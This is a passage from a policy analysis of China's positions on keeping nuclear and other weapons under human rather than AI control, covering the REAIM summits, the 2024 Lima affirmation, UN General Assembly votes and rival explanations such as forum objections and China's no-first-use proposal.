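According to Dawn, the declaration lists twenty principles that affirm human responsibility for weapons that use AI, encourage clear chains of command, and ask governments to share information about their oversight arrangements where national security allows. The declaration also covers risk assessment, testing and training. It is unclear from the press coverage whether it kept the nuclear clause from Seoul, so neither the Chinese nor the American decision should be taken as evidence of that country's view of the clause.

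Several delegates explained the low number by saying that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some governments hesitant to sign joint texts. Yasmin Afina, a researcher at the UN's disarmament research institute, said that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. Brekelmans described a prisoner's dilemma in which countries want responsible limits but fear limiting themselves while their adversaries do not. He said that Russia and China were moving very fast. These accounts help show the mood at the summit, but none is a statement of motive from Beijing or Washington.

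The United States had endorsed the broad promise in Seoul only seventeen months earlier, and its absence more plausibly reflects a change of administration and a cooler attitude to international texts on AI than a change of mind about human control. China's absence may not be a rejection of human control either, although China has no comparable record of endorsing the broad promise.

*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026) presents the REAIM documents as reflecting the "shared concern of the international community". It cites the Call to Action, the Blueprint and the expert report *Responsible by Design*, but not the A Coruña declaration. The concern may well be shared, but China has endorsed only the Call to Action, and fewer governments were willing to commit as the texts became more specific.

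Meanwhile, at a weeklong UN conference, the 75 countries committed to abolishing nuclear weapons called on every nuclear-armed state to keep its weapons under human control, according to the Daily Sitka Sentinel's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*. Neither China nor any other nuclear-armed state is among the 75.

China's next opportunity within REAIM will come in April 2027, when Kenya hosts the fourth summit. *Kenya to host global military AI summit in 2027* (Etyang, 2026) reports that it will be the first in the Global South. Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, wants it to focus on putting existing principles into practice through training, stronger institutions and international cooperation. An African host and an agenda of practical help would remove some of China's possible objections to the forum, but would not change the wording of the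 Blueprint.

| Text | Date | Nuclear clause | China | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM Call to Action, The Hague | February 2023 | None | Endorsed | Endorsed | Not invited |
| American Political Declaration, first version | February 2023 | Broad promise, addressed to all states | Did not join | Issued it | Did not join |
| American Political Declaration, final version | November 2023 | None | Did not join | Issued it | Did not join |
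| REAIM Blueprint for Action, Seoul | September 2024 | Broad promise | Attended, did not endorse | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| A Coruña Declaration | February 2026 | Not confirmed | Did not endorse | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

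## What China has said and how it has voted

China has said more about human control of AI than its record on joint texts suggests. Between 2021 and 2025, the government published four documents calling for human control, though none explicitly applies the principle to nuclear weapons. Xi Jinping did apply it to nuclear weapons in Lima in November 2024. A year later, China abstained when the UN General Assembly voted on a much broader version of the principle.

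### Four official documents

In December 2021 China submitted a position paper on military AI to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs wrote in the *Position Paper of the People’s Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021) that "relevant weapon systems must be under human control" and that people should be able to suspend them at any time. The ministry does not define which weapon systems are "relevant".

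China's choice of treaty suggests that it meant conventional weapons, and so does its other diplomacy under the treaty. *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics*, an analysis from the Lieber Institute at the West Point military academy, finds that China has set out its views on lethal autonomous weapons mainly in the treaty's group of experts. China has consistently told the group that such weapons must stay under meaningful human control to comply with the laws of war.

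However, the 2021 paper covers military uses of AI in general, and a nuclear missile whose software could choose when to fire would be a relevant weapon system on any ordinary reading. The sentence would still not cover the whole sequence from sensor to launch, because a program that interprets satellite data and estimates for the leadership how many missiles are coming is not obviously a weapon system.

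China refers to nuclear dangers indirectly in the paper. It asks major countries not to use AI in ways that deepen "strategic miscalculation" or damage "global strategic balance and stability", terms it also uses when discussing nuclear arms control. But the remedy it proposes there is restraint between states, and the sentence on human control comes later, under the heading of technological security.

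The second document, the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, covers more of AI but asks less of armed forces. It says organisations that develop AI should "ensure that AI always remains under human control", which applies to AI in general, and advises them to make systems more predictable and improve their data. China mentions military AI in only one sentence, where it asks countries to take a "prudent and responsible attitude". It did not repeat its demand from two years earlier that weapons stay under human control.

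The sentence on military AI is as mild in the original Chinese as in English. *全球人工智能治理倡议* (Global AI Governance Initiative), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, uses the phrase 慎重负责, which means "prudent and responsible."

China wanted other governments to treat the initiative as its official position. In *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*, Zhang (2023) asked the UN to circulate it as a General Assembly document. Mao Ning, the Foreign Ministry spokeswoman, also mentioned the initiative when reporters asked about the Seoul summit. Its text contains nothing on nuclear weapons, so it does not address the Blueprint's nuclear clause.

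In April 2025, five months after Xi affirmed the Lima commitment with Biden, China sent the UN its views on military AI under General Assembly resolution 79/239. This was China's next opportunity to put the commitment in an official document, but the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025) does not mention it. The submission recounts China's 2021 and 2023 texts and repeats the 2021 formula that relevant weapon systems must be under human control and that humans bear the final responsibility.

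The Chinese version, *中国根据联大第79/239(2024)号决议就人工智能军事应用机遇和挑战问题提交的文件*, has the slightly different wording 确保由人控制相关武器系统, literally "ensure that people control the relevant weapon systems". This specifies that people do the controlling, whereas "under human control" could also describe a system that somebody merely supervises. Little can be concluded from the difference, since the translator may just have reused the English from 2021. Neither version mentions nuclear weapons, so translation does not explain the omission.

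The fourth document, *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*, is the longest and most authoritative. It is a white paper from China's State Council Information Office, dated 27 November 2025. In a section on military AI, the government wants to ensure that "all relevant weapons systems are under human control to prevent unauthorized actions". The word "all" and the stated purpose are new, but the passage again refers to weapons without naming nuclear ones.

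The white paper's long section on nuclear weapons does not mention AI. It describes rules and technical safeguards against "unauthorized or accidental launch", and a highly centralised command in which units strictly follow the orders of the Central Military Commission, through which Xi and senior officers run the armed forces. This implies that people decide, because the commission consists of people. But it does not rule out software that advises the commission or transmits its orders, and a centralised system might be easier to automate than a dispersed one.

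In the same section, the government lists its past declarations on nuclear restraint, including a 1998 declaration in which China and the United States said they would not aim nuclear weapons at each other, and a similar statement by all five nuclear states in 2000. Neither this section nor the one on AI mentions the Lima affirmation. The omission is unlikely to be an oversight, because a General Assembly committee had voted three weeks earlier on a resolution that quoted the affirmation.

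The white paper's omission of the Lima sentence suggests that Chinese officials saw it as something Xi had said to Biden and had not made it standing doctrine. If China had regarded the sentence as an important part of its nuclear policy, it would probably have included it. Leaving it out did not retract it, however, and a summit readout has less standing than a formal declaration.

### What Chinese military officials added in 2026

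Military officials have since used the white paper's wording in public. China Daily's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026) reports that Jiang Bin, a Defence Ministry spokesman, repeated in March that all relevant weapon systems must be under human control. He was answering a question about reports that the US Department of War had demanded unrestricted use of American companies' AI, so repeating the principle was also a convenient way to criticize the United States.

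Meng Xiangqing, a professor at China's National Defence University, went a little further at the Shangri-La Dialogue, an annual security conference in Singapore, where he led the Chinese military's delegation of scholars. *解放军专家学者代表团团长谈AI发展* (Guo and Su, 2026) reports his view that humans must have the final say over weapon systems. He also wanted "control over war" (战争控制权) to stay firmly in human hands at all times.

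Control over war should include control over the decision to start a nuclear war. Meng also described the growing role of large AI models in wartime decisions as part of a dangerous trend, which is close to the concern behind the word "informing" in the broad promise. But Meng was speaking as the head of a group of scholars, and calling a trend dangerous falls far short of promising to stay out of it.

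### The sentence from Lima

The Lima affirmation is more specific than any of these statements, but it covers only human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In the White House account of the meeting on 16 November 2024, it follows a sentence on the two governments' dialogue about AI and their support for each other's AI resolutions at the UN.

In the American account, the sentence after the nuclear one seems to come from China's vocabulary. In it, the leaders stress the need to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner", the exact phrase China used in its 2021 position paper. Officials most likely negotiated the paragraph in advance, with the Americans asking for the nuclear sentence and the Chinese for the one after it. If so, China had time to consider the nuclear wording, and at least one side probably kept it narrow deliberately.

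Dawn's description of the matching Chinese summary confirms its substance but not its exact wording. The UN General Assembly later attributed the commitment to both China and the United States in resolution 80/23.

American officials did not overstate the sentence's significance. Free Malaysia Today's *Biden, Xi agree they won't give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024) quotes Sullivan calling human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons a "straightforward proposition" and "a good place to start". His words suggest he did not think China had accepted the broad wording of 2022.

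Sullivan also explained that neither government had seemed about to hand its nuclear weapons to AI, so both gave up little by making the promise. It still had some value, because a Chinese government that later wanted an automatic launch system would have to break a commitment by Xi himself or argue that the commitment did not cover the system.

The timing may also have made the promise easier to give. Free Malaysia Today describes the Lima meeting as probably the last between the two leaders. Sullivan told reporters that the countries had made progress on AI, counternarcotics and climate, according to the White House transcript. Both sides wanted to show results at a final meeting, and they could agree on a short sentence about nuclear weapons without working out what it required in practice.

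### The summits of 2026

The United States and China continued to talk about AI after Trump returned to office. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a bilateral AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The channel could help in a crisis by letting one government tell the other that a system had malfunctioned, but it would not by itself require either government to keep people in charge of that system.

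Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

The Shenzhen phrase is almost the wording of China's 2023 initiative, in which developers were to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". In both, it applies to AI as a whole. Taken literally, it is broader than the Lima sentence and includes nuclear launch, because an AI system that launched nuclear missiles on its own would not be under human control. But it would be much harder to catch a government breaking it. The Lima sentence identifies a particular decision that a person must make, while the Shenzhen phrase leaves each government to decide what control means for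 everything from chatbots to missile warning.

Bessent gave a more specific account on television, saying that humans would always be involved in military decisions. Voice of America (2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...*, found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks. Bessent may have been reporting a real exchange that neither government wanted to write down, or he may have turned China's general phrase into a military commitment. Even if his account is accurate, it would not show that China had accepted the broad promise, because "involved" is weaker than "control".

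Neither the Chinese phrase nor Bessent's summary mentions nuclear weapons, so the written record became less precise between Lima and Shenzhen, although its language became more sweeping. The 2024 sentence remains the best evidence of what China has accepted about nuclear weapons in particular.

### The votes in the General Assembly

China's votes at the UN show how it responds to texts that other governments have written. The General Assembly adopted resolution 79/239, on military AI, on 24 December 2024, and China submitted its views in the follow-up. A successor resolution came to a vote in 2025, sponsored mainly by the Netherlands and South Korea, which hosted the first two REAIM summits. It provided for informal exchanges on military AI in Geneva.

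The successor resolution passed by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). China neither opposed it nor abstained. The UN General Assembly's list of votes shows that China had also voted for the opening paragraph in the First Committee, so it almost certainly supported the whole text. Russia and the United States voted against it. The American delegation objected to "creating a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology", the Arms Control Association reports.

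The resolution on nuclear command, which became 80/23, had different sponsors. fundsforNGOs' *Understanding the UN’s Groundbreaking Resolution on AI in Nuclear Command Systems* (2025) names Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati, Malta and Mexico, none of which has nuclear weapons. The First Committee adopted it on 6 November 2025 by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The final vote on 1 December was almost the same.

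The table shows China's votes on these two texts and on two others from the same session, one on autonomous weapons and a Myanmar-sponsored one on nuclear disarmament. The UN's account of the December session lists only the states that voted against a text or abstained, so "in favour" is an inference for China in the first row and for France and the United Kingdom in the third.

| Resolution, 2025 | For–against–abstaining | China | France | Russia | United Kingdom | United States |
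|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI in the military domain | 167–5–5 | In favour | In favour | Against | In favour | Against |
| AI in nuclear command (80/23) | 118–9–44 | Abstained | Against | Against | Against | Against |
| Autonomous weapons | 164–6–7 | Abstained | In favour | Against | In favour | Against |
| Nuclear disarmament (committee vote) | 113–43–19 | In favour | Against | Against | Against | Against |

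Of the five nuclear states, China abstained on resolution 80/23 and the other four voted against it. RSIS finds it unsurprising that every nuclear-armed state either abstained or opposed the resolution. This is accurate, but it groups China's abstention with the harder position of voting against. China also broke with the other four altogether by voting for Myanmar's text, so solidarity among nuclear states is a poor explanation for its abstention.

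China abstained on resolution 80/23 even though it is willing to vote against nuclear resolutions. In the same session, it was one of only five states to oppose Japan's resolution on steps towards a world without nuclear weapons. It could have joined the other four nuclear states in opposing 80/23.

The vote on autonomous weapons is the closest parallel. China has called for human control of weapons since 2021, but it abstained on a resolution that encouraged further work towards international rules for autonomous ones. China can evidently support a principle in its own papers without voting for a text on the same subject. Its abstention on 80/23 is therefore compatible with the Lima promise, but does not confirm that China would extend that promise.

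A vote for Resolution 80/23 would have greatly broadened China's narrow promise, because the resolution's demand covers the whole command system. It would have committed China politically to something at least as broad as the promise the three Western nuclear states made in 2022.

The resolution's call for published national policies also applied directly to China, which had left such a policy out of a major statement, the white paper it issued only four days before the vote. States would inform other governments of their policies voluntarily and without prejudice to their national security, but China would still have had to write one.

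The resolution also conflicts with China's general approach to nuclear risk, because it sets one requirement for every nuclear-armed state. China's State Council Information Office wrote in the white paper that no risk-reduction measure suits every nuclear-weapon state, and China repeated this view at the 2026 review conference. A Chinese diplomat could have followed the white paper and declined to vote for the resolution even if they agreed that humans should control nuclear weapons. In Lima, however, Xi had accepted a common rule for China and the United States, so the objection cannot apply to every shared commitment.

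China often explains its votes in the First Committee. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025), a record kept by a disarmament group, lists Chinese explanations on autonomous weapons, Japan's resolution and the treaty that bans nuclear weapons. It lists none on the general military AI resolution, but China had little to explain there if it voted in favour. The abstention on 80/23 alone does not show which part of the text China disliked.

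The sponsors had tried to make the resolution easy for China to accept. They quoted the Lima affirmation in the preamble and urged other governments to make similar declarations, which presented China's own broad promise as an example. China still did not vote for the resolution, but neither did France or the United Kingdom, which makes China's decision look less unusual.

Resolution 80/23 ends by placing the subject on the provisional agenda of the General Assembly's next session, which opened in September 2026. There was no clear record of a vote on a successor resolution by early December, so China's 2025 abstention is still its latest known vote on the subject.

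## The view that China objects to the forum and the authors

China declined to endorse the broad promise in Seoul in September 2024, then affirmed the narrow one in Lima less than ten weeks later. One explanation is that China cared more about the forum and who drafted the text than about the wording. On this view, China agrees that people should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, but it does not want to sign texts drafted by the United States and its allies, and would rather settle such questions at the United Nations or with the United States as an equal.

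### Who holds this view

Chinese officials have stated parts of this view publicly, mostly about AI in general. At the first REAIM summit in 2023, Tan Jian argued for working through the UN. The South China Morning Post's *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence* contrasted this with the United States, which had put forward its own framework. In its Global AI Governance Initiative later that year, China supported discussions under the UN and opposed exclusive groups that hold back other countries' AI. After the Seoul summit, Mao Ning listed the principles that the Chinese delegation had presented there. The last was to "uphold multilateralism", according to the state-run Global Times' *Chinese delegation elaborates on China’s principles of AI governance at summit* (2024). In Chinese diplomacy, that phrase usually means working through the UN.

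Mao has also described China and the United States as sharing special responsibilities. In September 2026 she urged Washington to act on the understandings between the two presidents and said that "as two major powers in AI" the countries should cooperate more, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Three months earlier she had said that AI "should not be owned by major countries", according to the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on June 5, 2026* (2026). The two remarks are a little hard to reconcile, but neither gives China a reason to sign a text by American allies.

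None of these remarks explains the decision in Seoul, so the case for this view depends mostly on outside analysts. Tong Zhao, a nuclear expert at the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, said that month that Beijing might want to avoid supporting a mostly Western-led event organised by a US ally. He also offered several other possible reasons for the decision, some of them about China's own weapons, and said it was hard to tell whether concern about limiting AI in nuclear systems was the main one. His remarks appear in *Why US-China Rivalry ‘Impedes’ Global Efforts to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, a page from APLN, a network of Asia-Pacific security experts.

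Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, similarly notes that China affirmed human control jointly with the United States but has largely withheld support from "Western-driven" forums such as REAIM, even with South Korea as a co-host. This pattern does not establish a motive. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, also call the discussion of responsible military AI "Western-dominated" and want to make it more inclusive. They believe that all five nuclear states already accept human control as an implicit norm. If they are right, the remaining task is to find a text and a setting that all five can accept.

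### Who wrote the sentence

The objection to authorship is easiest to make about the nuclear clause. Su, Chernavskikh and Wan (2025) point out in *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that the Seoul clause repeats the wording of the 2022 British, French and American working paper. China had no part in writing that paper. The United Kingdom, one of its three authors, also co-hosted the summit, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI*.

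The Lima text probably had two authors, since the sentence after the one on nuclear weapons uses China's phrase "prudent and responsible". Ma Shengkun, who led the Chinese delegation in Seoul, had used the phrase there two months earlier. China could therefore present the paragraph as partly its own work, which it could not have done with the Blueprint.

Arthur Herman of the Hudson Institute, a conservative American think tank, made the much broader claim to Fox News (2024) that China is always wary of an international agreement of which it "has not been the architect". This is too sweeping, because China joined the NPT in 1992, more than twenty years after the United States and the Soviet Union had led the drafting. In 2025 it also voted for Myanmar's resolution on nuclear disarmament, which it had not sponsored.

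The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that China is reluctant to let its rivals write rules for its nuclear forces. China co-wrote the joint working paper of 2021 and the leaders' statement of 2022, but it did not join the Western paper or the Blueprint. The narrower claim still does not explain why China abstained on resolution 80/23, because the six sponsors had no nuclear weapons and the United States voted against the text. The resolution's preamble quotes the British and French promise, which could support the claim, but it also quotes the Lima affirmation.

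### Who was in the room

China attended the first two REAIM summits, so a complaint about exclusion would have to concern another country, most obviously Russia. DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use* reports that the organisers did not invite Russia to Seoul because of its invasion of Ukraine. They had left it out of The Hague for the same reason. Zhao thought China might also have wanted to avoid endorsing a proposition that it knew Russia opposed.

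There is some evidence of Russian opposition. In their March 2025 paper, Su and colleagues write that the United States raised AI in nuclear command among the five nuclear states and that Russia was reportedly reluctant to negotiate a shared commitment. Their source is an American statement from July 2024, so this is one side's account. The five-state talks would seem to suit China, because it has the same status there as the United States and Russia is present. If Russia was the reason those talks produced no pledge, their failure is not evidence against the view that China wants to negotiate as an equal.

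Loyalty to Russia explains little by itself, however. Russia was absent from The Hague, and China signed there. It was absent from Lima too.

The group that endorsed the Blueprint was also less Western than the argument implies. It included Pakistan, which has nuclear weapons and is a close military partner of China. Pakistan, Kenya and Singapore are also on the Spanish Foreign Ministry's list for the A Coruña declaration. The United States is not on the list, so by 2026 China could have signed a REAIM text without joining an American-backed initiative, but it did not sign. The host was still a member of NATO, but the objection to American leadership was much weaker.

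China's behaviour at the UN is the best evidence that it objects to the forum. According to Su and colleagues, General Assembly resolution 79/239 drew on the outcome of the Seoul summit. China almost certainly voted for the resolution's successor, which the Netherlands and South Korea sponsored in 2025. So China apparently accepted a text on military AI from two REAIM hosts once they had taken the subject to the UN. Su and colleagues note in their later report that China and Russia have also jointly called for multilateral work on military AI within the UN talks on autonomous weapons.

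Resolution 79/239 would be a better test of this view if only the forum had changed, but the March 2025 paper treats it as a text on military AI in general, separate from the few that deal with nuclear weapons. China may have liked the move to the UN, or it may have found a text on general military AI easier to support.

### The pressure on those who do not sign

A public list of endorsers also shows which governments did not endorse. About thirty governments at the Seoul summit did not endorse the Blueprint, but the headlines in DW and Fox News named only China. Fortune (2024) reported that the agreement "was not signed by China" and did not name any other government that had not endorsed it.

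The United States had already put public pressure on China that spring, when Paul Dean asked both China and Russia for a statement on human control. Asia Financial covered the appeal under a headline that named only China. By the time of the summit, the White House had also disclosed an earlier Chinese refusal, which GZERO Media reported. Signing in Seoul might have looked like giving in to an American campaign. It might also have suggested that China had been considering automated launch until other governments dissuaded it.

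China's Global Times showed a trace of this resentment when it complained that foreign media, including Reuters, had "hyped" China's absence from the list. But the complaint came after the decision and was about the coverage, so it is poor evidence of what the delegation was thinking beforehand.

China could also have avoided the bad headlines by signing, so this argument works only if Beijing found it more embarrassing to comply with an American request than to be named as a holdout. That is possible, since governments often refuse in public what they would accept in private. But the affirmation in Lima was public too, and it gave the Biden administration much of what it had asked for. Embarrassment may have made signing in Seoul less attractive, but it probably was not the deciding factor.

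### Safety rules from a stronger rival

A more substantial objection is that rules to reduce nuclear risk can favour the stronger side. Suppose a country with better sensors, more accurate conventional missiles and a larger nuclear arsenal proposes that both sides keep a human in charge of nuclear launch. The rule leaves all its advantages in place, and proposing it makes the country look responsible. The weaker country, which fears losing its missiles before it can fire them, has to promise restraint in the one area where a faster response might help. If it signs, it seems to accept that the remaining danger is a malfunctioning computer rather than its rival's superiority.

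Chinese scholars have described the fear behind this argument. In a 2018 report summarised by Saalman, Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng of Tsinghua University in Beijing argued that AI does not have to destroy a country's ability to retaliate, because weakening the credibility of that ability is enough to upset the balance between major powers. They worried about American technology for tracking and targeting mobile missile launchers, which China relies on to survive a first strike. More recently, Su and colleagues mentioned a test by Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States of algorithms that process sonar data to track Chinese submarines. All three governments could continue that work while keeping every promise about human control of nuclear weapons.

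Chinese officials have also asked for rules that would restrain the stronger side. In its 2021 position paper, China opposed using AI to pursue hegemony, or using an advantage in the technology to undermine other countries' sovereignty and territorial security. Ma told the Seoul summit that major powers should respect the security concerns of others and prevent an arms race, but the nuclear clause in the Blueprint does not require them to do either.

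In these texts, neither the scholars nor the officials argue that a promise of human control would legitimise American advantages. That claim is an inference from their fears and demands. The complaint about legitimacy that analysts have documented comes from other governments. According to Su and colleagues, officials from countries without nuclear weapons said in closed meetings that the focus on human control might legitimise human decisions to use such weapons. Their doubts led the United States to leave the clause out of its November 2023 declaration. That complaint applies to every nuclear arsenal, including China's, so it is not evidence of China's motives.

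The Lima sentence also weakens the inference, because Xi affirmed it even though it did not limit the same American sensors, missiles and submarine-hunting software. The argument is stronger against the broad promise, which would also limit how far China could automate its early warning to make up for a weaker position.

### A promise made directly to Washington

In the bargaining version of this view, China saw a promise of human control as a concession it could offer the United States. China would give up little by making the promise if it had no plans for automated launch, but American officials had publicly asked for it. If China had signed in Seoul, it would have shared the credit with some sixty other governments, and the United States would have owed it nothing in return. By waiting for Lima, Xi could make the promise to an American president in person, as the leader of the other major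 power.

China was treating nuclear talks as part of its wider relationship with the United States at the time. Around the time of Dean's appeal in May 2024, Asia Financial reported that China had declined a meeting to follow the arms control talks of November 2023. Two months later, Zhao (2024) wrote in *Political Drivers of China’s Changing Nuclear Policy* that Chinese officials were making it increasingly clear that the two countries should stabilise their political relationship before they took on nuclear issues. A summit in Seoul did nothing for that relationship, but a cordial last meeting with Biden could be presented as a step towards stability.

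The best evidence is a forecast made before both the Seoul summit and the Lima statement, so nobody can have fitted it to the outcome. In GZERO Media's *Keep the nuclear codes away from that robot*, Rick Waters and Jeremy Chan of Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, said they thought China agreed with the United States on human control. The article added that China might say so explicitly after the two governments' coming dialogue on AI, which took place in May 2024. Saalman traces the Lima sentence back to that dialogue. The statement came later than the article suggested, but it came through the bilateral channel.

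Chan also thought that China might hold back because of its disputes with Washington over no first use and the size of the American stockpile. Xi affirmed human control with both disputes unresolved, so if China was bargaining, it did not hold out for major concessions. Writing about nuclear states in general, Rand (2024) warns in *The Risk of Bringing AI Discussions Into High-Level Nuclear Dialogues* of tougher bargaining, in which states refuse to discuss command and control until they receive security guarantees, such as cuts in certain delivery vehicles. No such guarantee appears in the American account of the Lima meeting.

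Zhao suggested another concession China might want in return for its agreement. He said that China was interested in delaying its participation in international rules on AI to protest against American controls on exports of advanced chips. The controls were still in force when Xi met Biden in Lima, so either the protest did not extend to bilateral promises or it mattered little to the decision on the nuclear sentence. China plausibly gained status and a calmer meeting in Lima, neither of which would leave much written evidence.

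The bargaining version has had less support since then. CNAS (2026), a security think tank in Washington, reports that China raised AI as a general area for cooperation when Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, but the leaders did not discuss it in depth, and no further talks had followed by early May 2026. China's raising the subject first is consistent with the bargaining version. But Xi has not put the nuclear promise in writing again with Trump, the obvious recipient. Perhaps the promise lost its value once the American government began asking for it less insistently.

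### Clearance from the military

The Chinese delegation in Seoul may simply have lacked the authority to agree. Ma is a deputy director-general in the Foreign Ministry's arms control department. He could repeat existing policy on AI, but a new commitment on nuclear command would concern the Central Military Commission, which controls China's nuclear weapons and is not run by his ministry. In a nuclear campaign, the commission's orders would probably go straight to the launch units, according to the American military research that Saalman cites.

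The broad wording would have made clearance especially slow. To promise human control over everything critical to "informing" a decision, officials would need to know how the armed forces use software in radars, satellites and intelligence work, and what they plan to use later. The military might reasonably want months to consider that, which a two-day summit would not allow even if the hosts had circulated drafts in advance.

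The same reasoning would explain why China endorsed the Call to Action in The Hague and agreed to the sentence in Lima. The Call to Action had no nuclear clause, so the diplomats could endorse it without asking the military about nuclear command. The Lima sentence was short, and the two governments had about six months to prepare it after their dialogue in May. Xi also chairs the Central Military Commission, so he could settle any disagreement between the diplomats and the officers.

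This explanation is inferred from how the Chinese state is organised, not from any account of what happened in Seoul. It fits the events of autumn 2024 well enough, but it does not easily explain the two years since. Governments can endorse the Blueprint after the summit, and China still has not done so. Clearance does not usually take that long, even when it is slow. If the military has considered the clause and rejected it, the reason China has not endorsed the Blueprint is what the military wants to do with AI, not a delay in clearance.

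### The text that China did endorse

The main objection to this view is that China signed the 2023 Call to Action in The Hague, where nearly all the conditions said to have deterred it in Seoul were already present. The Netherlands, a NATO member, organised the Hague summit with South Korea, a treaty ally of the United States (Government of the Netherlands, 2023). Russia was absent, and the United States used the event to promote its own declaration.

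Saalman writes that China endorsed neither text, which would remove this difficulty, but she seems to be mistaken about the first, the Hague text. A Reuters report carried by the South China Morning Post at the time includes China among the signatories. Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* puts the number of states at 57, including every permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia. DW and Fox News also report that China endorsed the text.

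Herman does not address the objection in his published remarks, although the article that quotes him mentions it. Zhao's remarks suggest an answer. He describes China's approach as joining international discussions while being "extremely cautious about making specific commitments", and he notes that the Blueprint contains many commitments on military AI that China was not ready to make. This explains the difference between the two summits by the content of the texts, and hardly at all by who hosted the summits or wrote the texts.

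A defender of the forum argument could reply in two other ways, though neither Herman nor Zhao does so in these remarks. One is that authorship matters more when a text commits its signatories to more. The Dutch and South Korean text was vague and committed China to almost nothing, whereas the Blueprint included a sentence about nuclear weapons that three rivals had written. On this reading, China dislikes Western authorship in both cases but tolerated it in the first. The reply is coherent and fits Lima, where China accepted a specific sentence that it had probably helped to write. Anyone who makes this reply also concedes that the forum was not a sufficient reason to refuse.

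The other reply is that China had no comparable global initiative on AI when it signed in The Hague in February 2023, but Xi announced one that October, and endorsing another text after that would have drawn attention away from China's own. But the initiative never mentions nuclear weapons, so it does not compete with the Blueprint on that subject, and China could have promoted the initiative and still endorsed the Blueprint.

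## The view that China puts no first use before human control

China's AI initiative does not cover nuclear weapons, but a much older Chinese proposal does, and it might explain China's reluctance to sign other governments' texts. China wants all five nuclear-weapon states to promise never to use nuclear weapons first. On this view, Beijing thinks the main danger comes from policies that allow first use. A state can promise that a human will make the decision and still plan to use nuclear weapons first, and the promise may even make that plan look responsible. China would therefore want a no-first-use pledge before, or at least alongside, a pledge on human control.

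### Who decides and when

Suppose a country is losing a conventional war over an island. Its president consults advisers for two days, officers check every radar report by hand, and the president then orders a nuclear strike on the enemy's fleet. People controlled every step, so the country has kept both the narrow and the broad promise of human control. But it has also started a nuclear war, which a no-first-use pledge would have forbidden.

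The two pledges can come apart in the other direction too:

| Event | Human control over the decision | No first use |
|---|---|---|
| A president orders a nuclear strike in a losing conventional war | Kept | Broken |
| A machine retaliates after nuclear explosions on its country's soil | Broken | Kept |
| A president retaliates against an attack that turns out to be a false alarm | Kept | Broken by mistake |
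| A machine retaliates against a false alarm | Broken | Broken by mistake |

China's argument rests on the first row. Governments have found the idea of an algorithm launching nuclear weapons by itself "relatively easy to disavow", according to *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), a paper from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. No first use, by contrast, would require the United States and Russia to give up an option that both have deliberately kept.

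The last two rows are less comfortable for China. A state that has promised no first use must know whether the other side has already fired. If it waits for warheads to explode, it can have little doubt. If it launches on warning, which means firing once sensors report an attack and before anything lands, its pledge is only as reliable as the sensors and the software that reads them. Such a state needs people to check the warning so that it doesn't break its own pledge. A government that puts no first use before human control therefore still needs human control.

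### The pledge and the treaty proposal

China has promised no first use since its first nuclear test in 1964 and has urged the other nuclear states to do the same, as Li (2024) recalls in *Why a substantive and verifiable no-first-use treaty for nuclear weapons is possible*. In January 1994 it sent the other four nuclear-weapon states a draft no-first-use treaty, according to the Foreign Ministry's national report for the 2026 review conference, *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2026).

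China renewed the proposal in a two-page working paper dated 12 July 2024, *No-first-use of Nuclear Weapons Initiative* (2024), submitted to a preparatory meeting in Geneva. Woolf, Sokov and Dai (2024), in *Evaluating Current Arms-control Proposals*, reproduce the four elements that China offered for a treaty or, failing that, a political statement. Each party would promise not to use nuclear weapons first against another party "at any time and under any circumstances". Each would also support an early treaty banning the use or threat of use of nuclear weapons against countries and regions without them. A party could withdraw if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. The treaty would have no end date, and no party could attach reservations to it.

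The central promise is narrower than China's own pledge because it would protect only the other parties. The United States could still threaten to use nuclear weapons first against North Korea. But it would have to give up the threat of first use to defend Japan or a NATO member from a Chinese or Russian invasion, which is a large part of what its allies rely on. The four elements do not provide for inspections or address AI or who decides to use nuclear weapons.

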